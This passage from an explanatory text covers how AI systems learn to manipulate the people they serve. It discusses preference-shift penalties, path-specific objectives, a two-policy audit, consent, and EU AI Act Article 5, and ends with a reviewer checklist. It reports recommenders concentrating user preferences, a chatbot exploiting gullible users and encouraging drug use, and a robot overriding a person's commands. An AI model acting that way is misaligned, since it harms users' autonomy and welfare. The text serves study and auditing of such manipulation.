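Another approach keeps the long horizon and adds a penalty for changing people. The courtesy term for merging cars penalised extra inconvenience to a driver. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) penalises changes in what users like.

A recommender can't observe those changes, so the researchers first had to predict them. They represented a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. The item's value to the user was uᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries. They assumed that users choose with noisy rationality. A neural network then estimated a user's current preferences from her history of recommendations and clicks. Since nobody can supply the true preferences, the researchers trained the network by comparing the clicks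 its estimates implied with the clicks she made.

To predict how a new recommender would change a user's preferences, the computer draws a set of items from the recommender, simulates the user's choice, adds the items and the choice to the user's history, and repeats. In one test with 1,000 simulated users, this gave a good estimate of how their preferences would change under a recommender that had not produced any of the training data.

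Carroll and colleagues chose two ways a user's preferences could develop that they considered fairly safe, instead of trying to define a bad change. The preferences either stay as they were at the start or change as they would with a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The new objective adds up the value of the chosen items according to the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with random items. The recommender then gains less from items that only a changed user would enjoy.

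The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. All three measures count towards the total:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
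| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender satisfied users' current preferences best, but its choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. It had concentrated their preferences in one region. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the value measured by current preferences by 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not consider it slight.

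The long-horizon recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When they trained on the learned human model instead, the penalised version scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but put the harmful, unpenalised recommender's total at more than twice its actual value.

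The researchers built the simulation so that manipulation would be worthwhile, by making users more predictable in some regions of preference space, so it can't show how much real recommenders change people. The method also relies on a human model that click data may not identify. A user who starts clicking on cycling videos may have come to like cycling, or may believe that the site has little else to offer. Carroll and colleagues found that, in simulation, moderate errors in the assumed rule for how users choose items did little harm, and larger errors led to worse click predictions. But click predictions would not reveal a wrong explanation that fits the data equally well.

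The penalty would also discourage changes that people are glad of. A recommender that got someone interested in mathematics would lose reward, because the videos she now enjoys would score poorly under both her initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if shown random items.

### Scoring the agent as if the person had not changed

A designer can instead stop rewarding the agent for any benefit it gets by changing the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into an ordinary part, s, and a *delicate* part, z. The delicate part covers things, such as a person's political beliefs, for which a good reward is hard to write and deliberate harm is easy to do.

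A causal diagram of the problem has arrows from each action to what it affects and from there to the reward. If a path leads from the action through z to the reward, the agent has an incentive to control z. A *path-specific objective* cuts that path by scoring each action on the reward that would follow if s responded as usual but z developed as it would have under some default action.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot can shove them into the river. An ordinary agent shoves the person and collects 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person as still standing there after a shove, the short route counts as blocked, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot detects this and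 takes the short route.

The objective removes the robot's incentive to shove the person but doesn't forbid shoving. If the quickest step along the longer route would knock the person into the river, the robot would still take it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, so that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident.

In their recommender simulation, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the site as ordinary, since building loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. They tried three ways of estimating what the preferences would otherwise have been: simulating a random recommender, assuming a simple rule of change, and keeping the initial preferences fixed. All three slowed the change in preferences with little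 loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were completely random.

The choice of default matters here, as it did with the penalty. If the default keeps preferences fixed at their starting point, the person is locked in, as Bob was. Carroll and colleagues (2024) group this method with the natural-shifts objective, which can still push Derek into poetry because he would want to be a poet even without an assistant.

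Experiments with people generally can't measure a path-specific effect that unfolds over several steps, because the user would have to respond to the agent's action in some respects while her preferences developed as if it had not happened. A simulator can produce this combination, but only by relying on the human model's assumptions. Designers must also decide which changes in the person the agent should ignore when it plans. If a merging self-driving car ignores how another driver's braking would change in response to it, it can't plan a merge that depends on her making room. A designer might let the car consider her braking but not her growing fear of self-driving cars.

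Carroll and colleagues (2023) distinguish between removing an incentive, for example by limiting what a system can do, and hiding it by optimising with a deliberately inaccurate causal model. A path-specific objective hides the incentive. Changing people would still bring in more clicks in reality, so a company that compares several versions of its recommender and keeps the one with the most clicks can reintroduce the incentive. In the 2022 simulation, the researchers applied the path-specific score to this selection step too.

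### Training twice to find the influence

A designer can use the same idea to test whether an existing training setup rewards influence. The designer trains one policy with a simulated person whose cognitive state responds to the agent, and another with a simulated person whose cognitive state follows the default course whatever the agent does. Both simulated people still act on their current preferences and beliefs, and the rest of the training is identical. Any consistent difference between the two policies comes from the first one being able to change the person.

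Bob's ratings show what to look for. Over three steps, the policy trained with a responsive Bob shows him conspiracy theories every time, and the other does nothing. The designer then scores each policy with each Bob:

| Policy | Score with responsive Bob | Score with unresponsive Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with responsive Bob | 100 | −300 |
| Trained with unresponsive Bob | 30 | 30 |

The first policy is ahead by 70 points when Bob can change and behind by 330 when he can't, so its advantage comes entirely from changing him.

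In a real system, two training runs also differ by chance, so the designer needs several runs of each kind. The designer can then run the policies from the same starting situations to see where their actions differ most, and replay those situations to see how the simulated person changes afterwards. Tian and colleagues came close to this comparison when they simulated one robot that allowed for people changing their goals and another that didn't. An auditor would first examine the hard early pushes that only the first robot made.

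A difference doesn't prove manipulation. The teaching arm would also fail this audit, because it exaggerates its drift only to change what the user believes. Someone has to judge whether each difference is acceptable.

The audit can also miss harm. A chatbot that tells users what they already want to hear may do so with both simulated people, because it earns good ratings without changing anyone. If users in the human model can't become dependent, the two policies won't differ on that point either. The designer can test the audit's sensitivity by giving a few simulated users a known weakness, such as believing anything said confidently, and checking whether the audit detects the agent exploiting it. Results for each group of users are important because the chatbot of Williams and colleagues could single out a vulnerable 2% of users.

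### Asking permission

When influence is the purpose of the system, a designer can ask the person's permission instead of removing the incentive. Carroll et al. (2023) note that people who don't know a system is trying to change them can't consent to it and may fail to resist.

Tian and colleagues simulate a robot that changes a person's goals, and they state the assumption that "the robot knows best". When only one tray had room for the object, the robot could have told the person that the others were too full. She could then have checked for herself, or explained that she was about to empty one of them. Pushing against her commands gives her no chance to do either, and if its sensor is wrong, the robot will push her towards the wrong tray.

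Disclosure can make some lessons less effective. If someone learning to steer the arm knows exactly when it exaggerates the drift, she may discount what she sees. The designer could instead tell her beforehand that the arm will sometimes exaggerate errors during the first few minutes, and let her switch this off. She would then be consenting to a particular method for a limited time. Her consent is also easier to interpret if she gives it before the agent can influence her.

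Asking people whether they understand a system's influence is an unreliable check. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be mistaken about how the system works, and that the question can lead them to agree that the system changed them. A better check might be to have users predict what the system will do next and compare their predictions with its behaviour.

A designer can also limit the agent's influence directly. Tian and colleagues' simulations blend the person's and the robot's commands equally, so a robot that pushed left as hard as the person pushed right could hold the arm still. If the robot's share were 20%, the arm would still move right at 60% of the speed she asked for, so she could overrule the robot. A designer can also limit which subjects the agent may influence. An assistant might be allowed to correct a user's beliefs about a robot arm, whose drift anyone can measure,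 but not to change her political views or her opinion of the company that made it.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act adds a legal constraint to those of consent and good design. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using certain manipulative AI systems. The ban in paragraph 1(a) applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* accordingly calls the subject of this rule "harmful manipulation".

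The words "or the effect" matter for agents that learn to manipulate without anyone planning it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. So if a company's chatbot learned from user ratings to encourage drug use, the company could not defend itself only by saying that nobody had intended this. A self-driving car that edges over to make another driver brake seems far from what the ban covers, since the driver can see the car and usually loses only a little time.

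Proving a violation could still be difficult. Judging whether someone would "otherwise" have taken a decision means comparing it with what would have happened without the technique, which raises the same problem of choosing a comparison as the penalties and path-specific objectives do. Paragraph 1(b) separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That list does not include gullibility, the trait that distinguished many of the users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit.

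### A checklist for a reviewer

1. Write down whose preferences the score uses, and from what time. Work through one case in which the agent could change someone for the worse and another in which it could change them for the better.
2. Find the longest delay over which training credits an action with a later reward. Include any step where the company compares versions and keeps the one with the best results.
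3. If an overseer approves the agent's steps, check that the approval comes before the outcome is known. Check also whether the overseer is the person the agent might influence.
4. List which of the person's actions, beliefs and preferences the agent may change, and find out who decided this.
5. If there is a penalty or a path-specific objective, repeat the evaluation with a different default. Look closely at any policy that passes with only one of them.
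6. Refit the human model under another assumption about how people choose. If both versions fit the data but predict different changes in people, ask for an experiment that would separate them.
7. Train with responsive and unresponsive simulated people, and inspect the largest differences. Confirm that the audit can find a weakness that somebody planted on purpose.
8. Read conversations or watch interactions from the groups most likely to be vulnerable, not just a random sample.
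9. Read what users were told before they agreed, and try to withdraw consent as a user would. Withdrawing should not cost them the rest of the service.
10. For a system used in the European Union, record evidence on each condition in Article 5, including harmful effects that nobody intended.
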